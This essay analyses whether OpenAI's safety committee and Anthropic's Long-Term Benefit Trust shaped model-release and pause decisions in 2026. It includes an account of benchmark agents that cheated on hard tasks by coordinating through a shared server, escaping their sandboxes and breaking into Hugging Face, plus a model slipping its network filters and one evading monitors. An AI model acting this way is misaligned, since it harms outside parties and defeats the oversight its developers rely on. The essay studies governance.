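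The three researchers have an obvious grievance, and outsiders cannot settle who is right about the dismissals. But if the remaining staff are more frightened, their silence is weaker evidence that the company's claims are true, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds. Suppose employees had a 50% chance of publicly contradicting a false claim about the committee within a year, and would never contradict a true one. A year without a contradiction would then double the odds that the claim was true. If fear cut that chance to 20%, the same silence would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

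### Admissions

When a company publishes something embarrassing about itself, it is usually true. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI's technical report also disclosed the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

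These admissions concern models and staff, so they do not make OpenAI's sentence about committee oversight any more believable. A careful company might even be candid about a model and vague about its board. An admission that the committee had first heard of the July attack from the news, for example, would be much better evidence about oversight.

When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. New directors rarely write this about a company they have just agreed to oversee, so the statement is good evidence of his opinion. It does not show what the committee had done, since he had only just joined, and he added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Researchers can compare his statement with the committee's later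 approvals. If those do not mention this concern, either Christiano changed his mind or the approvals leave out his objections.

### Reasons for saying little

OpenAI promised in May 2024 to report on the committee's recommendations in a way "consistent with safety and security". Security is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could use, but a poor reason to withhold a meeting date. OpenAI disclosed in its posts about Astra that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. Disclosing how many times the committee had met to discuss Astra seems unlikely to be more dangerous. SB 53 allows developers to black out sensitive passages in the safety documents it requires, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security permits, and keep the full text for five years. Companies could follow the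 same rules for statements about their committees.

Competition is an even weaker reason for withholding such decisions. A planned launch date is commercially sensitive until the launch, and a failed test might help a rival's sales team. But in August 2026 OpenAI told its competitors that its largest planned training run was on hold and that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays". A company that can publish this can probably also disclose that its directors asked for two more weeks of testing on a model that is now on sale.

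The need for candid advice is a better argument for secrecy. Directors may raise fewer doubts if they expect to read them in the newspaper, and managers may bring them fewer problems. Publishing dissent without names would not help much on a committee of five. The usual remedy is to publish later. The US Federal Reserve releases minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Candour also does not require secrecy about whether the committee has ever asked to delay a release. Kolter answered that question in open court, and it is hard to believe that disclosing only the number, two, made any director more timid.

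Companies have another reason to stay silent, which they are less likely to give. If directors had doubts about a model that later hurt someone, a record of those doubts would help the victim's lawyers. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to say nothing even if its committee had done its job well, so silence should count only slightly against a committee.

Even given these reasons, a company could publish three numbers a year: how many releases its committee reviewed, how many it approved only on conditions, and how many it delayed. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires it to publish an annual report on its mission, which could include these numbers in one sentence.

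## Who decided to hold back OpenAI's models in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its strongest models several times. The public evidence mostly suggests that managers made these decisions, in response to security failures and by applying OpenAI's own written policy. The Safety and Security Committee probably knew about some of the decisions as managers made them, but nothing OpenAI has published about them shows the committee asking for anything management had not already planned.

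### OpenAI's decision path

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and defines High and Critical thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

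After staff test a model, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI wrote that models rated Critical also need them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Managers who rate a model Critical therefore have a reason to interrupt their own research.

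The committee does not have to approve anything on this path. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the framework still does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release. If managers followed the written steps exactly, the paperwork for a decision might not mention the committee, even though the committee could have overruled them.

OpenAI had also not written the safeguards for Critical models. It had promised to do so before any model reached that level, but Astra, then its most advanced upcoming model, reached it first. In August 2026, managers therefore had a rule requiring safeguards but no list of them, and no test for when work could resume. Somebody had to decide both, and a committee could have influenced those decisions without using a veto.

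Outsiders cannot be sure who did the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests an AI agent's hacking ability by having it break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model the company never meant to release. The agents had reduced safeguards and ran inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access.

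The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages, and then used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems. Redwood Research, one of the two outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents using the server as a message board and about 700 taking part in the attack.

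The warnings had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages on the server during training on 12 May, and one team noticed some of this later that month. Not For Private Gain reported that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days, and the agents soon found another way out.

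A governance body could have done the most good by changing the decision to restart in early July, but none did. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. If so, part-time directors probably did not know about it either.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The company then made a series of larger decisions:

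| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | Stopped the hacking tests, locked away the research model and disclosed the incident | Agents had escaped |
| By about 4 August | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Security work on its research systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Astra might be Critical |
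| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, with the largest planned run still on hold | Safeguards had to keep ahead of abilities |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | New requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards were sufficient |
| 20 September | Began another pause, covering its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| Late September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | It missed the company's safety standard |
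| 1 October | Ended the pause | Fixes and further testing |

### When the first pause began

OpenAI did not date the two-week pause, but its posts imply that it began by about 4 August. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it was already doing smaller-scale training again, which it later said had resumed after the pause. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's conclusion about Astra to the night of 6 August. That conclusion therefore cannot have started the pause, though worrying test results from earlier that week may have contributed.

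The Hugging Face attack is a better explanation. The week OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's 26 August account also listed delayed training runs in its response to the incident.

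The company was less direct with reporters, telling them that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may be true of some monitoring tools, which OpenAI had been developing for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with the dates if it also covers the pause. A company has an obvious reason to want investors and regulators to see a pause as foresight rather than a fix for something that went wrong.

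OpenAI followed its written policy more closely when it slowed Astra. Staff tested the model over a few days, OpenAI concluded on a Thursday night that it could not rule out Critical cyber risk, and on Friday it announced stricter controls. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) described these steps as following the framework's rules. Altman also cited safety in a post that Friday, writing that "we need a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

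The hold on the largest run is the hardest to explain from the outside. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that the run was still on hold, then restarted it two days later. It has not disclosed who approved the restart. In the 26 August post, it wrote that it was drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, so who had that authority may not have been settled that week.

### What the committee knew

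The committee probably knew about the two-week pause beforehand, so the claim that it influenced the pause would pass the hoop test. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new infrastructure controls "and their impact", and that the controls were slowing research. If those briefings continued, directors heard about slower research in the weeks when managers decided on the pause.

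But managers would also brief directors on the controls and their impact if they had already chosen the controls themselves. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would take its findings to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its investigation. It published those findings on 26 August. If the committee's formal review came at about that time, it was too late to affect the two-week pause but could have affected the restart of the largest run.

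When OpenAI slowed Astra, the committee had less than a day between the company's conclusion and the announcement. Directors could plausibly have held a call that night or seen early results before then, but OpenAI has not reported either.

The committee almost certainly reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, because overseeing major releases is its main job. The full board should have known something too, since OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief it periodically on safety and security, though that promise is weak evidence that a briefing took place in any particular week.

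### Looking for a demand

A recorded demand from the committee, such as for a longer pause or another test before the largest run restarted, would be strong evidence that it changed the decision. OpenAI has published no such record. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the committee or either board. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research vice president Amelia Glaese explained the pause to reporters. Glaese referred to requirements that "we have put in place", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

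The lack of any mention of the committee in the three posts is weak evidence that it did not force the pause. OpenAI had credited the committee in July with overseeing its investigation, so it was willing to mention the committee when that helped. Assuming a 40% chance that OpenAI would have mentioned the committee again if it had forced the pause, the probability of no mention is 0.6 if the committee forced the pause and 1 if it did not. This lowers a prior of 0.2 that the committee forced the pause to 0.13. The three posts count as one piece of evidence because the company probably had one policy on what to disclose.

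The two formal requests for a delay that Kolter described in court cannot concern any of these events, because he testified on 12 May 2026, the day agents left their first message on the server. His testimony still helps explain how the committee works. He said the committee had also often "asked for more data prior to final review", that this too had delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

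A request for data is much harder to trace than a veto, and a company might not attribute the delay it causes to the committee. If Astra was otherwise ready in late August and directors asked for one more set of results, the delay would be an intervention, but a public post might describe it only as further testing. Emails between the committee and the staff who prepared its papers are therefore more likely to show such an intervention than the minutes of its votes.

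Kolter's short answer is consistent with two possible explanations for the absence of pushback. Managers may have accepted demands they disliked, which would make the committee powerful, or the committee may have asked only for things managers were happy to give, in which case many of its requests changed little.

OpenAI has also edited its July post since publishing it. It replaced the sentence about the committee's oversight with a link to the findings but kept the line about briefings. The edit was natural once the investigation ended, but OpenAI's summary of the findings does not describe what the committee did. Researchers should save dated copies of such pages.

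### Pressure from government, investors and staff

Although the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, there is fairly good evidence that the government did not order the delay of Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. Officials were developing a process for reviewing new models at the time, and had some reason to claim credit for the delay if they had caused it. Government testing might still have affected the release date, since OpenAI promised to have agencies test the model.

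The coming share listing is a weaker explanation because it could have been a reason either to hold the models back or to release them. Investors would not want another attack on an outside company, but they also would not want OpenAI to lose customers to a rival. The listing may better explain why the company publicised its caution than why it was cautious. Internal messages that gave the listing as a reason for the pause would strengthen this explanation.

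Staff pressure is more plausible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman discussed a voluntary pause across rival labs at a staff meeting in September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

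Freedman's comment is an outsider's prediction, so it cannot show what managers were thinking. Staff pressure and the framework could also have worked together, because managers who feared losing more researchers had a reason to apply their written policy strictly. A company less worried about its staff might have found a way to rate Astra only High.

The attack by itself did not force OpenAI to pause. Axios reported that Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. According to the best available account, OpenAI's managers chose to pause.

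### September

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. After the delay, OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs, and it said that Astra-class models now had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Christiano joined the committee six days after the launch, too late to have affected it.

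On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and done more adversarial testing.

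KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* presented the pause in the context of reports that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Those reports came out shortly before OpenAI announced the pause. The dates make the escape the more likely cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dated the pause from 20 September, the day of the escape and several days before the reports. The reports could still have led OpenAI to extend the pause or announce it.

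The person who stopped the run was responding to an alert, so the committee is unlikely to have ordered that step. It is unclear whether the committee influenced the conditions for restarting. Christiano had joined two weeks earlier with a stated concern about losing control of AI, which is a good reason to look for the committee's influence but doesn't show that it had any. At least one change lasted into November, when OpenAI reported that frontier training ran without live internet access.

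GPT-6.1 Astra is the most promising place to look for an intervention by the committee. OpenAI chose not to release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The committee has an express power over releases, and directors and managers might disagree about whether a model is safe enough. But the quoted phrase doesn't identify who set the bar or who decided that the model had missed it.

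There are at least two other explanations for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause interrupted evaluations of OpenAI's most capable models, and the company could hardly release a model it had stopped testing. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that demand for GPT-6 Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage gave OpenAI less to gain from releasing another model, but it does not explain why the company would give safety as the reason.

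By mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models. Training records would show whether Astra was the withheld model with better safeguards or a new version that OpenAI trained because of the failure. The decision delayed the release by weeks in the first case and had a larger effect in the second.

### Grades for the 2026 decisions

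The table grades separately whether OpenAI changed what it would otherwise have done and whether a governance body caused the change. The evidence for the first claim comes largely from OpenAI, but the company is unlikely to have invented such costly measures. The table rates that claim only "likely" for the two release decisions because OpenAI had not published a release date that it then missed.

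| Decision | OpenAI changed course | A governance body caused it | Evidence that could change the second grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the hacking tests in July | Shown | Unlikely | A director's order from before staff responded to the alert |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Shown | Undetermined | Committee papers from 21 July to 4 August |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Shown | Undetermined | The approval for restarting it |
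| Slowing Astra's development on 7 August | Shown | Unlikely | A committee request to treat Astra as Critical, dated before 6 August |
| Delaying Astra's release to 3 September | Likely | Undetermined | The committee's requests for data in August |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Shown | Undetermined | Drafts of the conditions for restarting |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Likely | Undetermined | The release review and any objection in it |

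The two decisions graded "unlikely" each have a rival explanation that clearly fits better. Staff stopped the July tests in response to a security alert, and the framework already required safeguards for a model that might be Critical. Outsiders have no evidence of the committee's position on the other decisions.

### The open-weight model in 2025

OpenAI had delayed a model for safety testing before, when it postponed its open-weight model for the second time in July 2025. Altman announced the delay and said that once the weights were out, "they can’t be pulled back", as AI News reported. Aidan Clark, who led the model's team, said OpenAI's standard for an open-source model was high.

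OpenAI gave up ground to a competitor by waiting. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had introduced its Kimi K2 model that week. OpenAI therefore probably had a real concern about its own model, but that concern could have come from Clark's team, Altman or the committee.

Unlike the events of summer 2026, this delay could be one of the two that Kolter's committee formally requested, because it falls in the 20 months between OpenAI's announcement of an independent committee in September 2024 and Kolter's testimony. If OpenAI delayed ten models in that time, and the two requests were equally likely to concern any of them, the chance that this was one would be 20%. Altman did not mention the committee, but that barely lowers the chance, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

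The claim that OpenAI changed its plan is "shown", since it had set a release date and missed it. Whether the committee caused the delay is "undetermined". That grade would rise to at least "likely" if one of Kolter's requests dated from early July 2025, before Altman's announcement, and managers had until then planned to release on time.

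## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the decisions attributed to it

Anthropic's trustees act mainly through the directors they elect, so their influence is harder to trace than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which can order a release delayed. People have credited, or could plausibly credit, the Trust with a part in four kinds of decision: the choice of directors, the limited release of the Claude Mythos model in April 2026, a rewrite of the company's safety policy two months earlier, and the approval of certain safety reports. The trustees probably knew about most of these. In each case, the evidence is weakest on what management would have done without them.

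### The 2023 design

The Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues a stated aim instead of holding money for named people. Anthropic's lawyers explained the design on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees' special stock, Class T, lets them elect more directors as time passes and the company raises more money, with a majority due within four years in any event.

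The lawyers also described three ways to amend the arrangement. Under one, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic, which regarded the Trust as an experiment, called this a failsafe in case the trustees used their power badly. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, since by then the company would have more experience and more at stake.

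Anthropic published neither the trust agreement nor the percentages, so outsiders could not judge how hard the failsafe was to use. The terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz published *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that called the Trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit to its share-sale documents.

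### The founders' share

A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders own so little of the company that outside investors could easily outvote them without this share. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei owns only about 2%. If the other six founders each own roughly as much, as Amodei has said, the seven together own about 14%. The Class F share has no vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot use it to remove those directors.

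The Trust has limited control over one of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, calls it a "designated" seat. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. Anthropic issues employees, but not the founders, a separate class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters", presumably including this one.

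| Decision | Who makes it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the Trust's four directors | The Trust | No vote by stockholders or employees |
| The "designated" director | The Trust | The nominating committee can refuse, and employees then vote |
| The other three directors | Stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their share votes in proportion to the ordinary stockholders |
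| Most Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board's general power over management |
| Risk Reports that rely heavily on the risk from other developers' models | The same two officers | The board and the Trust must both approve |

### Conflicting accounts of who can overrule whom

Accounts of the Trust's power differ, mostly because the writers had different decisions in mind. Bilanz wrote that it can block major decisions. Weinberg and Pau, two months earlier, credited it with one major formal power, the election of directors. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

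The Trust has no general right to block company actions. Class T stock carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the trustees cannot vote down a merger or a product launch. loops found that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Trustees who objected would then have to persuade the directors they had elected. Their only direct veto, over some Risk Reports, comes from a company policy that the board can rewrite.

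Mowshowitz's conclusion is consistent with how the designated seat works. If the Trust wanted to stop a release that management supported, its four directors would win the vote four to three if they all sided with the trustees. If the designated director sided with management, the Trust would lose by the same margin. It could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse, and employees could then keep the director in place. The trustees can therefore count on choosing only three of the seven directors without anyone else's agreement.

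The membership of the nominating committee therefore matters. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders hold more than half of the general vote, so it can do without some of the independent directors and committees that Nasdaq otherwise requires. But if directors loyal to the Trust dominated the nominating committee, the employees would rarely get a vote.

loops found no override in the pre-listing charter, and inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement. That is consistent with the 2023 failsafe and with Fortune's report, but all three accounts predate the October filing, and the amendment clause of the filed agreement now governs. If that clause counts the founders' 50.1% towards a supermajority, no group of investors can end the Trust unless the founders agree. Otherwise, the founders have much less say, because their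 own stock is perhaps 14%.

### Who can enforce the agreement

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duties, so its founding document has to give that right to somebody. According to Sharma, the filed agreement gives it to the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share. Outside stockholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and keep at least that much throughout the lawsuit. The 10% excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares trustees own.

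Ten per cent is a very large holding in a company of this size. If the voting shares were worth $1 trillion, a group would need $100 billion of stock. The threshold may also get harder to reach, because the non-voting shares held by Anthropic's business partners generally become voting shares when sold to unaffiliated buyers.

Most of the people who can enforce the trust agreement are either the trustees themselves or people the Trust is supposed to watch. An investor with $100 billion at stake could sue, but would probably rather stop the trustees from delaying a product than make them more cautious. At OpenAI, two attorneys general with no money in the company can enforce the safety committee's powers. Sharma points out that the limits on enforcement apply to the trust agreement, so stockholders keep some other remedies.

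### The claim that the Trust is powerless

In 2024 the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the unpublished agreement might make it obvious that the Trust had no real power. If the stockholders' failsafe were easy to use, investors could remove the Trust whenever it became inconvenient. A later edit weakened the argument by noting that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority the failsafe requires.

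The October filing addresses much of this worry. The Trust's right to elect a majority of directors appears in documents that carry legal liability for false statements, and the agreement itself is open to inspection. The founders' share gives no vote on the Trust's directors. The Trust has real power on paper because it can elect four of seven directors, even with a check on one of them.

The post also raised a broader concern that the Trust's actual powers may differ from its formal ones, which no filing can settle. The Trust's job is to act against people with enormous financial incentives. OpenAI's board had the votes to keep Altman out in 2023 and still took him back. Anthropic's trustees would face founders with a large following among the staff, many of whom own stock. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote if a dispute over the designated seat reaches them, while OpenAI's had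 to threaten to resign to get their way.

Defenders of the Trust can reasonably reply that choosing most of the directors is about the strongest power an outside body could have, since directors can dismiss the chief executive. Trustees do not need to review every launch if they can replace the people who do. They also get more information than their formal powers suggest. Weinberg and Pau reported that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The version of the safety policy in force before 2026 also called for the company to send them its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release.

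The limits on the Trust can be defended too. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate, so without some check, four or five people could do what they liked with one of the world's most valuable companies. The paper that Fortune covered in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's partly because investors could end the Trust. Investors may also be more willing to accept such a body if they can end it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that the founders' share could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, while concentrating authority in a small group.

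Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, also helps. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the same article that the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly.

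Mowshowitz made a different criticism, that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members, who include a former central banker and an astrophysicist, are well qualified to judge whether a chief executive is honest or a board is doing its job, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous. This matters for tracing interventions because a trustee who hears only management's analysis will seldom have grounds to disagree with it.

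### The directors the Trust chose

Electing directors is the Trust's best-documented activity. It chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and later chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Nobody doubts that the Trust was informed and took a position, but it is unclear whether management wanted anyone else.

All four had run large companies or managed their finances, and a management team preparing to sell shares might have picked the same people. The absence of open conflict between the Trust and management is not evidence either way, since a tactful trustee would settle disagreements over candidates in private. A list of candidates showing that management had preferred somebody else would be strong evidence that the Trust intervened.

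The Trust's existence probably made the board different from one that the stockholders would have elected. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock chose Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and without the Trust they might well have filled more seats. But the founders set up the Trust themselves in 2023, so seats for independent directors were part of management's plan.

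The Trust's directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. They lost that majority little more than a month later, when Kreps resigned in May. loops attributed the resignation to a probable conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty on 28 October, which left Amodei to break any tie.

The trustees may have been waiting for the new rules on the designated seat, or searching for somebody willing to join shortly before a huge share sale. The trust was also short of trustees. Still, if they had seen their board majority as an urgent safeguard, they would probably have filled the seat with a temporary director. The vacancy is modest evidence that they did not expect a fight with management that summer.

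### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It did not release a model of that class to the public until 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Holding back its strongest model for about two months cost Anthropic sales, so if the trustees caused the delay, it would be their most important known action.

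The evidence that the trustees played a part in the limited release is a Financial Times report citing one unnamed person, who said they had encouraged it. They plausibly knew about the plan, since they often attend board meetings, and "encouraged" suggests that they took a position. But the word doesn't show what management already intended, and people more often encourage an existing plan than one the other side opposes.

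The unnamed person may have had a reason to exaggerate, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and both the company and the trustees would have benefited if the Trust had looked active. The chance that the newspaper would get such an account might be 0.3 if the trustees changed the decision and 0.2 if they only agreed with it. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability that they changed the decision from 0.2 to 0.27.

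Management had good reasons of its own for the limited release. Nolan reported that Anthropic initially considered the model too dangerous to release, and giving defenders a head start was a sensible way to use it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) credited Claude with helping cyberdefenders find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. The model may also have been expensive to run for millions of customers.

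Government orders are a rival explanation for the later restriction on Mythos 5, a newer model, but not for the April restriction. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic on 26 June to give Mythos 5 to some approved organisations. The government had intervened two weeks earlier, after both the April release and the public release of 9 June.

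A dated release plan from before the trustees heard about the model would be the best evidence. If it included a general launch in April, and the next version limited access after a meeting with the Trust, the claim that the Trust changed the decision would be at least "likely". If the first plan already limited access, the trustees only agreed with management.

### The February 2026 policy change

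Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful competitors carry on. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the October filing, where Anthropic treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

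The board was supposed to consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy. If Anthropic followed that rule, the trustees knew about the February change beforehand, and the claim that they influenced it passes the hoop test. But the consultation doesn't show whether they supported the change, were indifferent to it, or firmly objected and were ignored. The trustees could not have blocked the change through the board on their own, because Trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until April.

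Two founding trustees left the Trust on 21 January, the day Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined and about a month before the change. The timing is only weak evidence that they left over a disagreement, because trustees serve one-year terms and departures at the end of a term would look the same. A statement by either departing trustee about the draft policy would be much better evidence.

The trustees may have obtained a vote on some Risk Reports in return for the lost pause commitment. The current policy gives the Trust this vote, and a trustee worried about losing the commitment could reasonably have asked for a vote on the hardest cases. If the rule first appeared in the February version, the drafts would show whether it was there before the trustees commented. If a trustee asked for the rule after a draft without it, and a later draft included it, that would be good evidence that the trustees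 intervened. Without the drafts, it is just as likely that the staff who wrote the policy thought of the rule themselves.

### Whether a Risk Report has needed the Trust's approval

A Risk Report needs the Trust's approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. The rule is sensible because any company in a race could use that argument to justify almost any release, and so could its competitors.

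However, management writes the report, and the rule applies only if the report relies "heavily" on the argument about competitors. One report could stress Anthropic's safeguards and mention competitors in passing, while another reached the same conclusion about the same model mainly by comparing Anthropic with its competitors. Only the second would go to the Trust for approval. A trustee who wanted to make the rule work would ask to see every report and decide whether it relied on the comparison.

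The rule probably did not apply to the limited release of Mythos. Anthropic held the model back because its abilities were unusually dangerous, so it could hardly argue that other developers' models already posed the same risk. A company that is catching up has much more reason to make that argument. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when its models had lost ground to competitors such as OpenAI's Astra, so Risk Reports from that autumn are the best place to look for a case where the rule did apply.

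To show that the Trust intervened, a researcher would need to find a refusal, a condition or a revised report, since an approval alone would not be an intervention. The easiest case to trace would be two versions of a Risk Report, with a new safeguard added to the second before the Trust approved it.

The trustees can also describe their work publicly in the commentary that ends Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, which the company intends to publish every year. A trustee's signed account of a disagreement there would be much better evidence than an unnamed person's remark, because management would have had every opportunity to contradict it.

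| Claim | Grade | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust chose directors whom management did not want | Undetermined | Lists of candidates and management's comments on them |
| The trustees caused the limited release of Mythos | Undetermined | The release plan from before they were briefed |
| The Trust changed the February 2026 policy | Undetermined | Drafts from before and after the consultation |
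| The Trust's approval rule applied to the limited release of Mythos | Unlikely | A Risk Report for Mythos that relied on other developers' models |
| The Trust refused or amended another Risk Report | Undetermined | Successive versions of a report that needed its approval |

### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, served as a trustee for about seven months before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer in August 2026. The rule against trustees owning shares protects their independence much less if they can expect well-paid jobs at the company afterwards.

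The timing complicates the study of the Trust further, because his term covered the February policy change, the Mythos release, Narasimhan's election and Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke as a trustee on 9 July. If he was already discussing a job during any of those decisions, his support for management's position would be weaker evidence that the position was sound. There is no sign that he did anything improper. The date of the first conversation about the job, and a record of whether he withdrew from decisions after it, would largely settle the matter.

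His move can also be read more favourably. Few people know both AI and government well, so the company and the Trust will often want the same people. He gave up his seat instead of holding both positions, and he may bring the trustees' concerns into management's meetings, which he will attend far more often than they do. He was also one of several trustees, so his vote alone could not have decided what the Trust did.

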